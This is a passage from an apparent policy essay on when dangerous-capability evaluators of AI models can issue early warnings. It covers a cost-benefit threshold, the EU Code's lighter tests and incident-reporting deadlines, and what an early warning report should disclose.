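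The same formula gives a different threshold for warnings, because a warning leads to a different action. If extra security costs one unit and would prevent a loss of 51 units, the net gain when the warning is correct is 50. The precaution is then worthwhile if the probability that the warning is correct is above 1/51, or about 2%. Evidence far too weak to show that a model is dangerous can therefore justify restricting access while evaluators investigate. A single success also needs less checking than a claim of inability, since evaluators only have to confirm that it was genuine.

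The EU Code already combines quick and thorough assessments. Developers must run lighter tests throughout a model's life. These don't have to meet the full requirements for rigour, but their results can prompt a complete assessment. The rules for serious incidents are similar. A developer must report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days and a serious cybersecurity breach within five, even if it only has a reasonable suspicion that its model was involved. It must record what it doesn't yet know and update the report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved. These deadlines apply only to incidents, but evaluators could report alarming test results in the same way.

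A low threshold for early warnings will produce false alarms, and people may start to ignore the warnings if most are wrong. Companies may also have a commercial reason to describe their models as frighteningly capable. An early warning should therefore state how many attempts the evaluators made, how many succeeded and what they haven't yet checked. If publishing the log would help attackers, the evaluators can give it to an outside evaluator, who may be able to confirm one success long before anyone can estimate the success rate.
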